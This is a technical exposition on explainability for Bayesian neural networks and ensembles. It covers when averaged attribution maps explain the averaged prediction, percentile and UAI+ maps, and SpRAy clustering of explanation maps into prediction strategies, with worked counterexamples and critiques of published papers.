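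Averaging Shapley values over several networks gives the Shapley values of their average prediction, but this depends on the value function being linear in the output. Losses generally aren't linear. For example, if two networks output 2 and 0 where the true value is 1, each has a squared error of 1, but their average output has no error. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for measures of a feature's importance over a whole data set. One of them, LOCO, is the increase in loss when a model lacks the feature. Another, SAGE, uses the Shapley formula to divide the reduction in loss among the features. In the paper's benchmarks, both came closer to the true importances when computed for the ensemble's averaged prediction than when averaged over its members.

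Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins for 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank health study. Their ensemble of ten models explained 62% of the variance, while its members averaged 54%. The ensemble's LOCO scores identified IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins with known links to fat mass. When they averaged the members' scores instead, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero. So the order of averaging and explaining can change a scientific conclusion.

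LIME comes in versions that fall on both sides. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), the default implementation minimises

Σᵢ π(zᵢ)(f(zᵢ) − β · zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²

This is a ridge regression with solution β = (ZᵀΠZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀΠy, where y lists the network's outputs on the altered copies. The matrix multiplying y doesn't depend on the network, so LIME in this form is linear as long as every network receives the same copies. If each network receives newly drawn copies, the equality holds only on average over the draws. Setting λ = 0 gives the unpenalised fit, and *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) treats the default penalty as weak enough to ignore. The same paper notes that LIME usually displays only the five or so image patches with the largest positive coefficients, which is a nonlinear selection.

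A lasso fit penalises the absolute values of the coefficients and sets small ones to exactly zero, which also breaks linearity. Chen and colleagues list LIME and Grad-CAM as methods whose mean map generally differs from the map of the mean prediction. This is true of the sparse version of LIME they describe, but not of the ridge version.

Two small networks are enough to check the remaining cases. Let network A be f = 4x₁ − x₂ and network B be f = x₂. The two are equally probable, and the input is (1, 1). Their average is f = 2x₁. For the lasso row, suppose the penalty moves every coefficient 1 closer to zero.

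| Method | Map of A | Map of B | Mean of the maps | Map of f = 2x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LRP-0, occlusion, unpenalised LIME | (4, −1) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| LRP-ε, with ε = 1 | (3, −0.75) | (0, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.13) | (1.33, 0) |
| LRP-γ, with γ = 1 | (3.43, −0.43) | (0, 1) | (1.71, 0.29) | (2, 0) |
| LIME with a lasso fit | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Positive part of the gradient | (4, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0) |
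| Absolute value of the gradient | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Gradient divided by its largest absolute score | (1, −0.25) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.38) | (1, 0) |

LRP-ε multiplies each score here by |f|/(|f| + ε), a factor that depends on the output. With ε = 0.01 the two maps differ by only about 0.003, so a small ε often does little harm, though it matters more where a neuron's incoming sum is close to zero. A more basic problem is that LRP-ε can give different maps to networks that compute the same function. A network that runs A and B side by side and averages their outputs computes the same function as f = 2x₁, but its LRP-ε map is (1, −0.08) instead of (1.33, 0). The mean output therefore has no unique map under this method. Lin and colleagues note that methods based on removing features avoid this problem because they always give such networks the same map.

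LRP-γ gives x₂ a mean score of 0.29 although the average function ignores x₂. Bykov and colleagues use LRP-ε in their quantitative test on digits and LRP-CMP in their ImageNet examples. The theorem doesn't cover the average maps from either method, however well they locate the evidence.

Grad-CAM uses a hidden layer's feature maps, so it depends on the weights directly as well as through the output. If the networks run side by side as one combined network with stacked feature maps, the combined network's signed sum is still the mean of the separate networks' signed sums. But standard Grad-CAM then keeps only the positive part of the sum, and the table's fifth row shows how this affects an average.

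Taking absolute values or rescaling the maps can stop the average explanation from explaining the average prediction, but only if it is done before averaging. Dividing every map by the same number is harmless, even before averaging. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) rescales each neural network map to norm 1 to make it comparable with maps from other kinds of model, then averages them all. This gives each model a similar weight, and the average map no longer explains the models' average output.

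### Which average prediction?

For a classifier, "average prediction" is ambiguous even when the attribution method is linear. Many networks compute a logit, a score that can take any value, and then convert it to a probability, which for two classes is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a logit s. Bykov and colleagues define the predictive distribution by averaging probabilities, but the lemma applies to the average of whatever function f stands for. If f is the logit, the mean explanation accounts for the mean logit rather than the mean probability.

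Take two equally probable classifiers with one input and the logits 4x and −x. At x = 1:

| | Logit | Gradient of the logit | Probability | Gradient of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 4 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.071 |
| Second classifier | −1 | −1 | 0.269 | −0.197 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.625 | −0.063 |

The mean logit gradient is positive, which suggests that increasing x makes the class more likely. But a small increase in x lowers the posterior predictive probability. The conflict remains if we convert the average probability of 0.625 back into a logit, because the gradient of that logit is about −0.27.

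This is because the gradient of a probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. This factor is 0.018 for the first classifier, which is almost certain, and 0.197 for the second, so the second has about eleven times the weight. Someone who wants to explain the predictive probability should multiply each network's logit gradient by its own p(1 − p) before averaging, or take the probability as f from the start. The lemma then gives the right answer. This doesn't work for LRP-0, because its equivalence with gradient times input relies on ReLU layers, and the step from logits to probabilities is not a ReLU layer.

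For the same classifiers, occlusion gives x a score of +0.125, because both output 0.5 at x = 0 and setting x to zero therefore lowers the average probability from 0.625 to 0.5. This is consistent with the gradient of −0.063, since the average probability rises as x increases from 0, peaks near 0.7, and is falling at x = 1.

A network with the average weights can compute a different function from the average prediction. Let f = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), and suppose two samples from the posterior have weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 2) and (2, 1). Both networks output 2x for positive x, and so does their average, but the network with the average weights (1.5, 1.5) outputs 2.25x. Bykov and colleagues use the network with the mean weights as their baseline, and the theorem doesn't relate that network's explanation map to the mean explanation.

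### What the mean leaves out

Even when the theorem holds, scores with opposite signs can cancel, so quite different posteriors can have the same mean map. In the first row of the table of methods, x₂ has a score of −1 in network A and +1 in network B, so its mean score is 0, which is correct for the average output, 2x₁. But a third feature that neither network used would also have a mean score of 0, and someone who saw only the mean map could not tell it from x₂, which both networks use.

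*Beyond single-model XAI* counts the cancellation as an advantage because it penalises features whose attributions vary greatly in sign across the models. This makes sense for someone who wants a cautious list of supporting evidence.

Averaging can also hide disagreement when no score is negative. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes models in which the random seed determines which of several correlated features is dominant. Its remedy, DASH, averages the attributions of independently trained models, which evens out the scores within a correlated group. For the either-or posterior, with the maps (1, 0) and (0, 1), this gives (½, ½), and another large ensemble would give nearly the same result.

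But DASH does not change the deployed model. Suppose that model is the network with weights (1, 0). If the sensor for x₁ fails and reads zero, the output falls from 1 to 0, even though the mean map gave x₁ only half the credit.

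## What do percentile, union and intersection maps show?

The mean explanation doesn't show how much the sampled maps differ. In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) proposed taking a percentile of the scores at each feature instead of their average. They developed this method for LRP and called it Bayesian LRP. In one example, VGG16, a widely used image network, classifies a photograph as a castle. Standard LRP gives positive relevance to the castle, but also to a lamppost and a car. They then sampled networks with MC dropout and took the 5th percentile of the scores at each pixel. In this map the castle stays red (positive) and the lamppost turns blue (negative). At the 95th percentile the lamppost is red again, so it counts as evidence for a castle in some sampled networks and against it in others.

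### Percentiles of the scores

A percentile map gives each feature a chosen percentile of its scores across N sampled maps. Chen and colleagues sort the N scores from lowest to highest and take the score in position ⌈αN/100⌉ as the αth percentile, where the brackets mean rounding up. Much software interpolates between neighbouring scores instead, which changes little when N is large. In 2025, Bykov and colleagues extended the idea to any attribution method. They call the map of 5th percentiles the intersection map and the map of 95th percentiles the union map.

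With 100 samples, a feature's score in the intersection map is the fifth smallest of its 100 scores. If that score is positive, so are the 95 scores above it, and at most four of the sampled networks can give the feature zero or negative relevance. Over the whole distribution, the 5th percentile q satisfies P(Rᵢ < q) ≤ 0.05, so at least 95% of the networks give the feature a relevance of q or more. A positive q therefore means that at least 95% of the networks give the feature positive relevance, and a q of 0.3 means that at least 95% give it 0.3 or more.

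For a feature to have a positive score in the union map, only 5% of the networks need to give it positive relevance. A feature that only three networks in 100 use doesn't appear in the map, so the name "union" is approximate. "Intersection" is approximate too, because a strict intersection would take the smallest score at each feature, while a strict union would take the largest.

For negative scores the two maps swap roles. A feature is blue in the intersection map if at least 5% of the networks give it negative relevance, but blue in the union map only if at least 95% do. The blue lamppost therefore shows that its support for "castle" is uncertain, not that the networks agree it counts against "castle". Bykov and colleagues seem to infer such agreement in 2020 for an image of lung tissue, when they write that the model captured both the cancerous areas (red) and the non-cancerous areas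 (blue) with high certainty at the 5th percentile. For the blue areas, only a negative 95th percentile would justify that claim.

In the 2025 paper, Bykov and colleagues show the maps for a photograph of a tiger cat, again with VGG16 and MC dropout. The intersection map highlights only the eyes and the nose. A standard heatmap covers almost the whole cat except the whiskers, which the union map adds. So nearly all the sampled networks gave positive relevance to the eyes and nose, while a minority of at least 5% gave it to the whiskers.

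Colour strength is harder to compare between maps because Chen and colleagues rescale each map for display, so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. An intersection map whose highest score is 0.001 then has the same range of colours as a union map whose highest score is 10.

### The share of networks that use a feature

A percentile map fixes a share of the networks and gives a score. UAI+, which Bykov and colleagues introduced along with the union and intersection maps, fixes a score and gives a share. Attribution methods differ in scale, so they first apply what they call group normalisation, which divides the positive scores in all N maps by the largest score in any of them:

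M = the largest score of any feature in any of the N maps

UAI⁺ᵢ = the share of samples in which Rᵢ / M > 0.05

The value 0.05 was chosen because it was roughly the smallest positive relevance visible in a heatmap. It is a display convention with no statistical meaning.

The published definition of UAI+ has the inequality reversed. Bykov and colleagues' 2021 preprint and the 2025 version both define UAI+ as the probability that a feature's relevance is less than the threshold, which would give 1 to a pixel that no network uses and 0 to a pixel that every network uses. But the captions describe red as high importance, and in a test with digits on photographic backgrounds, 79% to 94% of the relevance in the UAI+ maps fell on the digit, which took up about a quarter of the image. The share below the threshold is very unlikely to have produced that result, because it is highest for pixels the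 networks don't use. From here on, UAI+ means the share above the threshold.

The paper's figures use red for a share of 80% or more, so a feature that 85 of 100 networks use is red in the UAI+ map but has no positive score in the intersection map.

Group normalisation makes UAI+ sensitive to a single extreme score. Suppose 99 of 100 networks give a feature a score of 1, and no score anywhere is higher. The threshold is 0.05 and UAI+ is 99%. If the remaining network gives some other feature a score of 30, the threshold rises to 1.5 and UAI+ for the first feature drops to zero, although that feature's percentiles don't change. Drawing more samples can raise M but never lower it, and under a Laplace approximation, where the weights have no upper limit, UAI+ need not converge as N grows.

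### Maps of spread and agreement

Chen and colleagues add three summaries. The variance map contains the sample variance of each feature's scores, sᵢ². The coefficient of variation compares the spread with the mean score R̄ᵢ:

CVᵢ = sᵢ / (|R̄ᵢ| + κ)

Here κ is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. Two features with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 10 and 0.1 have the same variance, but their coefficients of variation are about 0.1 and 10. When the mean is very close to zero, the coefficient depends mostly on κ, so Chen and colleagues use this map only for features whose mean relevance is not negligible.

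Chen and colleagues' third summary is the agreement set, which contains every feature that scores above δ in at least a fraction η of the samples. It resembles a union when η is low and an intersection when η is high. Applying a cut-off to UAI+ also produces an agreement set, with δ equal to 5% of the largest score. Chen and colleagues define these sets but leave testing them to future work.

The other summaries were tried on a network that classifies voltage disturbances in a power supply. For an interruption, the coefficient of variation was highest near the transition between normal and interrupted voltage, where explanations from the members of a deep ensemble differed. For notches, which are short and intermittent, the mean map was diffuse, but the 95th percentile map still showed several narrow peaks.

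That ensemble had five members, so the 5th percentile was the minimum (⌈0.05 · 5⌉ = 1) and the 95th was the maximum. A feature therefore drops out of the intersection map if even one network doesn't give it positive relevance. Agreement among all five is also weak evidence. Even if only 55% of the networks that training could produce gave a feature positive relevance, all five members would do so about one time in twenty. Bykov and colleagues report that 100 samples were enough for stable results.

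Absolute values are another complication. Chen and colleagues convert signed scores to absolute ones in most of their experiments. If one does this before taking percentiles, a feature that scores +1 in half the networks and −1 in the other half has an intersection score of 1. This score reflects the feature's importance in every network, but not the fact that its direction is opposite in the two halves.

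### Four summaries on protein sequences

Amiaud-Plachy, Bent and colleagues (2026) applied these maps in *Bayes-PD* to a Bayesian network that predicts how likely a protein is to bind to a target molecule. The training data came from phage display, a laboratory technique for screening millions of proteins at once. The team drew 100 networks from the approximate posterior, computed integrated gradients for each, and combined the maps using the mean, union, intersection and UAI+.

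The proteins were antibodies, which bind mainly through stretches known as complementarity-determining regions (CDRs). Amiaud-Plachy and colleagues therefore checked whether the scores were higher inside the CDRs than outside. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen position inside a CDR outranks a randomly chosen position outside. They then compared groups with low and high aggregated scores:

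- With the union map, the AUC rose steadily from the low-scoring groups to the high-scoring ones.
- With the mean, the higher groups tended to do better, but there was no steady rise.
- UAI+ behaved much like the mean.
- With the intersection map the trend was reversed, and the lowest-scoring group had the best AUC.

Amiaud-Plachy and colleagues conclude that an intersection map picks out features that are consistently negligible, or even negative, and is ill-suited to finding positive evidence. This seems inconsistent with the definition, since a high 5th percentile requires nearly all the networks to give a high score. The way they treated signs may explain the discrepancy. They say they computed the AUC with a threshold on absolute relevance. If they took the absolute value after the percentile, a position with a score of −3 in five networks and 0 in the other 95 would count as 3 and outrank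 a position that every network scored at 2.

Their version of UAI+ also counts absolute scores, so strong evidence against binding raises it as much as strong evidence for. They add that the threshold needs tuning for each attribution method, which is the problem group normalisation addresses.

### Three posteriors with the same mean map

All the summaries so far, apart from the normalising constant in UAI+, treat each feature separately. The two-feature network f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows what this leaves out. At the input (1, 1), its gradient-times-input map is simply (w₁, w₂). Consider three posteriors:

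- In A, every network has the map (0.5, 0.5).
- In B, half the networks have (1, 0) and half have (0, 1).
- In C, half have (1, 1) and half have (0, 0).

B is the either-or posterior from before. A and C can both come from one trained network. Suppose a hidden unit adds the two inputs and the output layer halves the sum. With dropout off, the map is always (0.5, 0.5). With a dropout rate of one half, software usually doubles the activations of the surviving units to keep the average output unchanged. The map is then (1, 1) for the half of the masks that keep the unit and (0, 0) for the half that remove it.

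| Summary | Question about a feature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | What is its average score? | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Intersection map | What score do at least 95% of networks reach? | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Union map | What score do at least 5% of networks reach? | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| UAI+ | What share of networks clearly count it as positive evidence? | (100%, 100%) | (50%, 50%) | (50%, 50%) |
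| Variance | How much does its score vary? | (0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Coefficient of variation, tiny κ | How much does it vary relative to its mean? | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Agreement set, η = 95%, δ = 0 | Do at least 95% of networks score it above zero? | both features | neither | neither |
| Covariance | Does its score rise with the other feature's? | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Every summary except the mean distinguishes A from B, but only the covariance can tell B from C. In both B and C, each feature scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, so no choice of percentile or threshold can tell them apart.

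The difference between B and C matters to anyone who relies on the prediction. In B, each network uses a single input, and they all output 1. In C, each network uses both inputs or neither, and outputs 2 or 0. With two features, the variance of the output distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 in B and 1 in C. With more features, the variances of the output and of the scores together give only the sum of all the covariances. The full covariance matrix for an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 2.5 billion entries, so clustering whole maps is usually a more practical way to find which features the networks use together.

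In B, neither the union map (1, 1) nor the intersection map (0, 0) is the explanation of any sampled network. Their scores add up to 2 and 0, although every network outputs 1. In C, the same two maps are the explanations of sampled networks. A union map therefore can't show whether its features ever appear together in one network's explanation.

An intersection map full of positive scores can mislead in the same way. If each network ignores exactly one of 25 features, and each feature is ignored by 4% of the networks, then every feature has positive relevance in 96% of them. All 25 features therefore appear in the intersection map, even though no network uses all 25. Bykov and colleagues describe the intersection map as showing a strategy that the Bayesian network uses, but it is safer to treat it as a list of features that are each used by nearly all the networks, though not necessarily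 together.

### Reading a blank intersection map

The intersection map can have no positive scores even when every network finds plenty of evidence. Suppose an object has ten parts and each network uses nine of them, with the omitted part varying evenly across the networks. Each part has positive relevance in 90% of the networks, which is below 95%, so the map is blank even though any two networks share at least eight parts. The map is also blank if each network uses only one part, again varying evenly, but then most pairs of networks have no parts in common.

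If every part that a network uses scores 1, the union map is the same in both cases and shows all ten parts. UAI+ is 90% for each part in the first case and 10% in the second, so it is the natural map to check when the intersection map is blank. The union map can also be blank even though every network has a clear map of its own. With thirty parts and one part per network, each part has positive relevance in only about 3% of the networks, so the union and intersection maps are both blank.

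Features can also drop out of the intersection map because their scores are noisy. If a feature's scores have a Gaussian distribution, the 5th percentile is the mean minus 1.64 standard deviations. A feature with a positive mean therefore drops out once its coefficient of variation exceeds about 0.61. At that threshold, 95% of the networks still give it positive relevance. A weak but real contribution can therefore disappear while a strong one with the same variance stays.

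### Caution against coverage

A feature is positive at the αth percentile if at least roughly (100 − α)% of the networks give it positive relevance. This threshold is 99% at the 1st percentile, half at the median and 1% at the 99th. Raising α can only add features to the map. A low percentile leaves out evidence that some networks don't use, while a high one includes evidence that only a few use, along with those networks' mistakes. The right percentile depends on which of these errors is worse.

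Bykov and colleagues give an example from pathology, where a low percentile could direct a pathologist first to the areas on which the networks agree. A high percentile would be better in screening, where missing a small group of tumour cells is the worse error. This is sensible advice about the order in which to examine a slide.

They also make a stronger claim, that low percentiles can help identify the tissue most likely to be cancerous. But the percentile measures agreement between networks trained on the same slides, which can all make the same mistake. If a staining artefact accompanied cancer throughout the training data, every network could rely on it, and it would remain in the map even at the 1st percentile.

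## How can different prediction strategies be separated?

Grouping similar maps with a clustering algorithm can show which features the networks use together. The algorithm would return the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the posterior in which each network uses only one of the two features, and (1, 1) and (0, 0) for the posterior in which each network uses both or neither. Bykov and colleagues therefore cluster the sampled maps of an image and interpret each cluster as a prediction strategy, a pattern of evidence that a group of networks relies on.

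Bykov and colleagues use SpRAy, which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) developed in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* to find out how a single classifier handles thousands of images. They trained one classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and SpRAy grouped the classifier's maps for pictures of horses into four clusters. One cluster highlighted the horse and rider, and another the wooden hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two highlighted the same cue, a source tag printed on about a fifth of the horse pictures. One of these contained portrait images and the other landscape images, presumably because the shape of the picture affects where the tag ends up in the resized map. Bykov and colleagues avoid this problem because all their maps are of the same image.

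### From maps to clusters

In the first step of SpRAy, Bykov and colleagues make the maps comparable by rescaling each one so that its positive scores lie between 0 and 1 and its negative scores between −1 and 0. This removes differences in overall size, so (1, 1) and (5, 5) become the same map. If they scale positive and negative scores separately, as their description suggests, (10, −1) and (10, −10) both become (1, −1), although the second has ten times as much negative evidence.

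Bykov and colleagues then shrink the maps by average pooling, which replaces each block of pixels with its mean. Blocks of 4 by 4 would reduce a 28 by 28 pixel map from 784 scores to 49 and cut the standard deviation of independent pixel noise to a quarter. They recommend average pooling because it gives clusters whose strategies look different, so the distinctness of the clusters depends partly on the settings.

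The next step links each map to the k maps most similar to it:

mᵢⱼ = 1 if map i is among the k nearest neighbours of map j, or j among those of i; otherwise mᵢⱼ = 0

The result is a graph with one node per map. Its Laplacian is the matrix L = D − M, where M holds the links and D is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each map. To see why the Laplacian is useful, give each map i a number vᵢ. Then

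vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², summed over all linked pairs

This sum is small when linked maps have similar numbers. It is zero only if the numbers are equal across every link, which makes them constant within each connected piece of the graph. L therefore has as many zero eigenvalues as the graph has connected pieces. An eigenvalue slightly above zero can indicate two pieces with few links between them.

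If three maps lie near (1, 0) and three near (0, 1), then with k = 2 each group forms a triangle, and the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding a single link between the triangles changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The eigengap, the large jump after the second eigenvalue, still suggests two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.44 is proportional to (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1), so its signs separate the two groups.

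With more maps and clusters, an algorithm called k-means separates the maps. It assigns each item to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its items, and repeats until nothing changes. Here k is the number of centres, not the number of neighbours. Bykov and colleagues write that they apply k-means to the N eigenvectors, one for each map. Using all N would fail because they form an orthogonal matrix, in which any two rows are √2 apart, so every map would be equally far from every other. They presumably followed the usual procedure, which keeps only the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, as many as there are clusters.

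Finally, t-SNE plots the maps as points on a plane, keeping close neighbours together where possible. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this step optional and not strictly part of the analysis.

### Seven clusters for one pair of trousers

Bykov and colleagues summarise each cluster by its mean map and by its share of the samples, which they call the strength of the strategy. For a cluster c with N꜀ of the N maps,

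R̄꜀ = (1/N꜀) Σ R(x; W), summed over the samples in c, and s꜀ = N꜀/N

If the cluster means use the original scores instead of the rescaled ones, their sum, weighted by the strengths, equals the mean explanation. For a linear attribution method, each cluster's mean map also explains the average output of the networks in that cluster.

A cluster's strength estimates the probability that the approximate posterior gives it. With 100 maps, a strength of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. A cluster's size is not quite the same as its importance to the prediction, though Bykov and colleagues also describe it that way. If 10% of the networks output 20 and the rest output 1, the average is 2.9, and the small cluster contributes 2 of it.

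Their example uses Fashion-MNIST, a data set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained a LeNet, an early and simple convolutional network, for 50 epochs with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 64 images. During training they randomly mirrored and distorted the images and changed their brightness and contrast. The network had dropout layers with a rate of 0.5 after each of its two pooling layers and after the layer that flattens the feature maps into a list. For one image of trousers, SpRAy divided the sampled maps into seven clusters with visibly different means.

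The appendix doesn't give the number of maps or the value of k for this example. The attribution method is also uncertain, because the caption reads "absolute gradient" in the 2021 preprint but "gradient" in the 2025 version. With absolute values, a network in which brightening a pixel raises the trousers score can end up in the same cluster as one in which brightening it lowers the score.

The dropout scheme may have produced some of the seven groups. The dropout layers after pooling remove whole channels, and the first convolutional layer of the original LeNet has only six. If this network also has six, that layer has 2⁶ = 64 possible masks, and the clusters might largely reflect which channels are missing. Comparing the masks within each cluster would be an easy test.

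### From posterior modes to patterns

In the 2021 preprint, Bykov and colleagues concluded from such clusters that Bayesian networks "implicitly employ multiple heterogeneous prediction strategies", and they presented this as a discovery. They reasoned that the posterior has many modes, or separate peaks, that each mode is approximately a prototypical strategy, and that clustering the maps makes the modes visible.

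The 2025 version is more careful. Bykov and colleagues now write that they "do not assume that clusters correspond to distinct posterior modes" and offer the clusters as a way to explore the diversity of explanations. They also acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the chosen approximation and don't establish that the true posterior has several modes. They removed the claim of discovery from the abstract, which now refers only to exploring how the reasons for a prediction may vary.

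However, the revision is incomplete. The introduction still contains the claim of discovery and equates modes with strategies, and the caption to the trousers figure still describes each cluster as a mode. The disclaimer more accurately describes what the experiment supports. All the trousers maps come from dropout masks on one trained network, so they can't show whether a second training run would produce the same seven patterns.

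### Why modes and strategies come apart

A posterior can have millions of modes that share one prediction strategy, because reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. Ten different neurons have 10! = 3,628,800 orderings, each of which can produce a separate mode. SpRAy would correctly put the explanation maps from all these modes in one cluster.

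The reverse can happen too, with one mode producing several clusters. Consider the network

f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + b)

For positive x₁, the output is the larger of x₁ and x₂ + b. Suppose the training data determine every parameter except the bias b, whose posterior is a narrow Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. At the input (1, 1), a network with negative b has the gradient (1, 0) because its second ReLU is off. When b is positive, the second ReLU is on and the gradient is (0, 1). The sampled maps therefore form two fully separate clusters, each with a strength of about 50%, even though the posterior has a single mode.

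These are the same maps as in the either-or posterior, but here the networks compute almost the same function, since for positive x₁ their outputs differ by at most as much as their biases. The maps form clusters because the input happens to lie at a kink. Deep ReLU networks have many kinks, so gradient maps are especially likely to form such clusters.

### Clusters in a single cloud

Clustering algorithms divide data even when the data contain no groups. For the two-feature network with a Gaussian prior, the maps (½ + t, ½ − t) form a single cloud along a line around (½, ½). If we run k-means with two clusters, without rescaling the maps first, it splits this line at about t = 0. The cluster means are about (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Someone who saw only these means would conclude that one group of networks relies on x₁ and the other on x₂, although maps near the middle are the most common.

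The eigengap is supposed to prevent this by indicating how many clusters to ask for, but small eigenvalues alone don't indicate the number. Suppose 100 maps form an evenly spaced chain, with each map linked only to the next. The graph is in one piece, yet ten of its eigenvalues are below 0.08, on a scale that runs to almost 4. They rise smoothly (0, 0.001, 0.004, 0.009 and so on), with no clear gap to indicate a number of clusters, but someone who counted the eigenvalues close to zero could still report ten clusters.

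The choice of k also matters. With k = 1, random points on a line form roughly one disconnected piece for every three points, so a hundred maps drawn from a single Gaussian would give about 33 zero eigenvalues. A larger k joins these accidental pieces but can also join real clusters to their surroundings. Each map needs k neighbours, so a strategy can't form a separate piece unless at least k + 1 of the sampled networks share it. With 100 maps and k = 10, any strategy with a strength below 11% is always linked to another group.

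A t-SNE plot is poor evidence for the number of clusters. The algorithm turns distances into probabilities that two maps are neighbours, then arranges the points on the plane to reproduce those probabilities. It adapts the size of the neighbourhood to the local density, so a tight group and a loose one can look equally large. The distances between groups aren't to scale either, and with small neighbourhoods even a single cluster can appear as several.

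### When is a cluster a strategy?

The easiest check is to draw new posterior samples, repeat the procedure, and see whether similar mean maps and strengths appear again. With MC dropout, retraining the network from a new random start is a harder test, because all the masks share one set of trained weights. A cluster that fails these checks deserves little attention. But the Gaussian example would pass easily, since k-means would split the line near the middle every time.

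Comparing the real clusters with a single-cluster null deals with that case. The null is a set of artificial maps drawn from one Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real maps. Many such sets go through the same pooling, graph and clustering, and the test checks whether the real clusters are more distinct than nearly all the artificial ones. For the either-or posterior, the null is exactly the Gaussian line above. Dividing that line into two clusters leaves about 36% of its variance within the clusters, whereas the real maps, all (1, 0) or (0, 1), leave none. A single curved or skewed cloud can also differ from a Gaussian, so passing the test doesn't prove that there are several clusters.

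Another check is whether a different attribution method divides the networks in the same way, though this is weak evidence unless the methods differ in kind. In the network with the uncertain bias, integrated gradients from a zero reference and LRP-0 both reproduce the two gradient clusters, but occlusion does not. Setting either feature to zero barely changes the output because the other feature remains, so every occlusion map is close to (0, 0).

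Changing the image gives the most direct evidence of whether two clusters represent different strategies. If they do, removing the region that one cluster highlights should lower the output of that cluster's networks much more than the output of the other cluster's networks, and the same should hold with the clusters swapped.

| | Either-or posterior | Gaussian posterior | Uncertain bias |
|---|---|---|---|
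| What the networks do | Half use only x₁, half only x₂ | They weight x₁ and x₂ in continuously varying proportions | They all take roughly the larger of x₁ and x₂ |
| Do the two clusters return in new samples? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Variance of the gradient maps left within two clusters | 0% | 36%, as in the null | 0% |
| Does occlusion give the same two clusters? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average output of each cluster with x₁ set to 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | About 1 in both |

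No single row of the table identifies the either-or posterior, so at least two of the checks are necessary. The null comparison rules out the Gaussian posterior, and removing x₁ rules out the uncertain bias.

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited images to confirm the strategies that their maps suggested. Cutting the source tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the decision of the classifier whose maps highlighted the tag, but barely affected a deep network trained for the same task, whose maps highlighted the horse and rider. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the first classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". SpRAy also revealed a cue that they had missed when they inspected the deep network's maps by hand. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding at the edges of the pictures, and changing the padding strongly affected its output.

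Bykov and colleagues report no such intervention for the trousers. A suitable one would use counterfactual testing, which the review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* describes as altering one or a few causal factors while holding everything else constant. One could choose the regions from half of the sampled networks, assign each network in the other half to a cluster by its map, and then remove those regions from the second half's input. It would also help to show the same networks other pictures of trousers. If they divide into the same groups, the clusters reflect something general about the networks; if not, the clusters may be peculiar to one image.

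### Comparing what the networks have learned

An attribution map for one photograph doesn't reveal what else a network would accept as evidence for the class. Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks*, addressed this with feature visualisation, which needs no photograph. The method starts from a random picture and adjusts its pixels to raise the network's score for a class:

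v̂ = the v that maximises a(v) + r(v)

Here a(v) is the class score of the picture v, and r(v) represents measures that discourage fine noise. Grinwald and colleagues took 512 steps for each picture, randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling it. This gives each posterior sample its own picture of, for example, an ideal farm.

Grinwald and colleagues trained another network to turn each picture into a short list of numbers, because a pixel-by-pixel comparison would wrongly treat a barn on the left and a barn on the right as different kinds of evidence. The training brought cropped, recoloured or mirrored copies of the same picture close together and pushed different pictures apart. They then applied k-means to the lists. To check that the random starting point didn't dominate the result, they made five pictures for each of 100 networks. Pictures from the same network were much closer together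 than pictures from different networks.

For the class "farm", 100 networks were drawn from each of several approximate posteriors for a large network trained on photographs of scenes. The farm pictures contained red barns, tractors, animals, crop fields and fences. A Laplace approximation gave two clusters, in which nearly every network had learned almost all of these features. MC dropout gave five to seven clusters, and at a dropout rate of 5% some of them specialised in barns, tractors or animals. MultiSWAG, which fits a Gaussian around each of several separately trained networks (ten here), gave about ten clusters that mostly matched its Gaussians. Only three of those clusters differed clearly in content, and the other seven contained all the farm features.

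Some clusters reflected style more than evidence. At a dropout rate of 25%, several differed in colour scheme, and one contained a mixture of all the farm features in shades of grey. Grinwald and colleagues also chose the number of clusters by eye, partly according to whether recognisable concepts such as animals were grouped together, which accounts for some of the agreement between clusters and concepts.

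Grinwald and colleagues' best evidence is an experiment with a photograph of a farm and ten networks sampled using dropout. Four networks classified the photograph correctly, and the other six labelled it "barn" or "vegetable garden". Most of the six had animals in their feature visualisations, while the four had none. When Grinwald and colleagues pasted a tiny sheep from another photograph into the picture, all ten networks labelled the picture "farm". They give two similar examples, one with a horse and one with a red barn.

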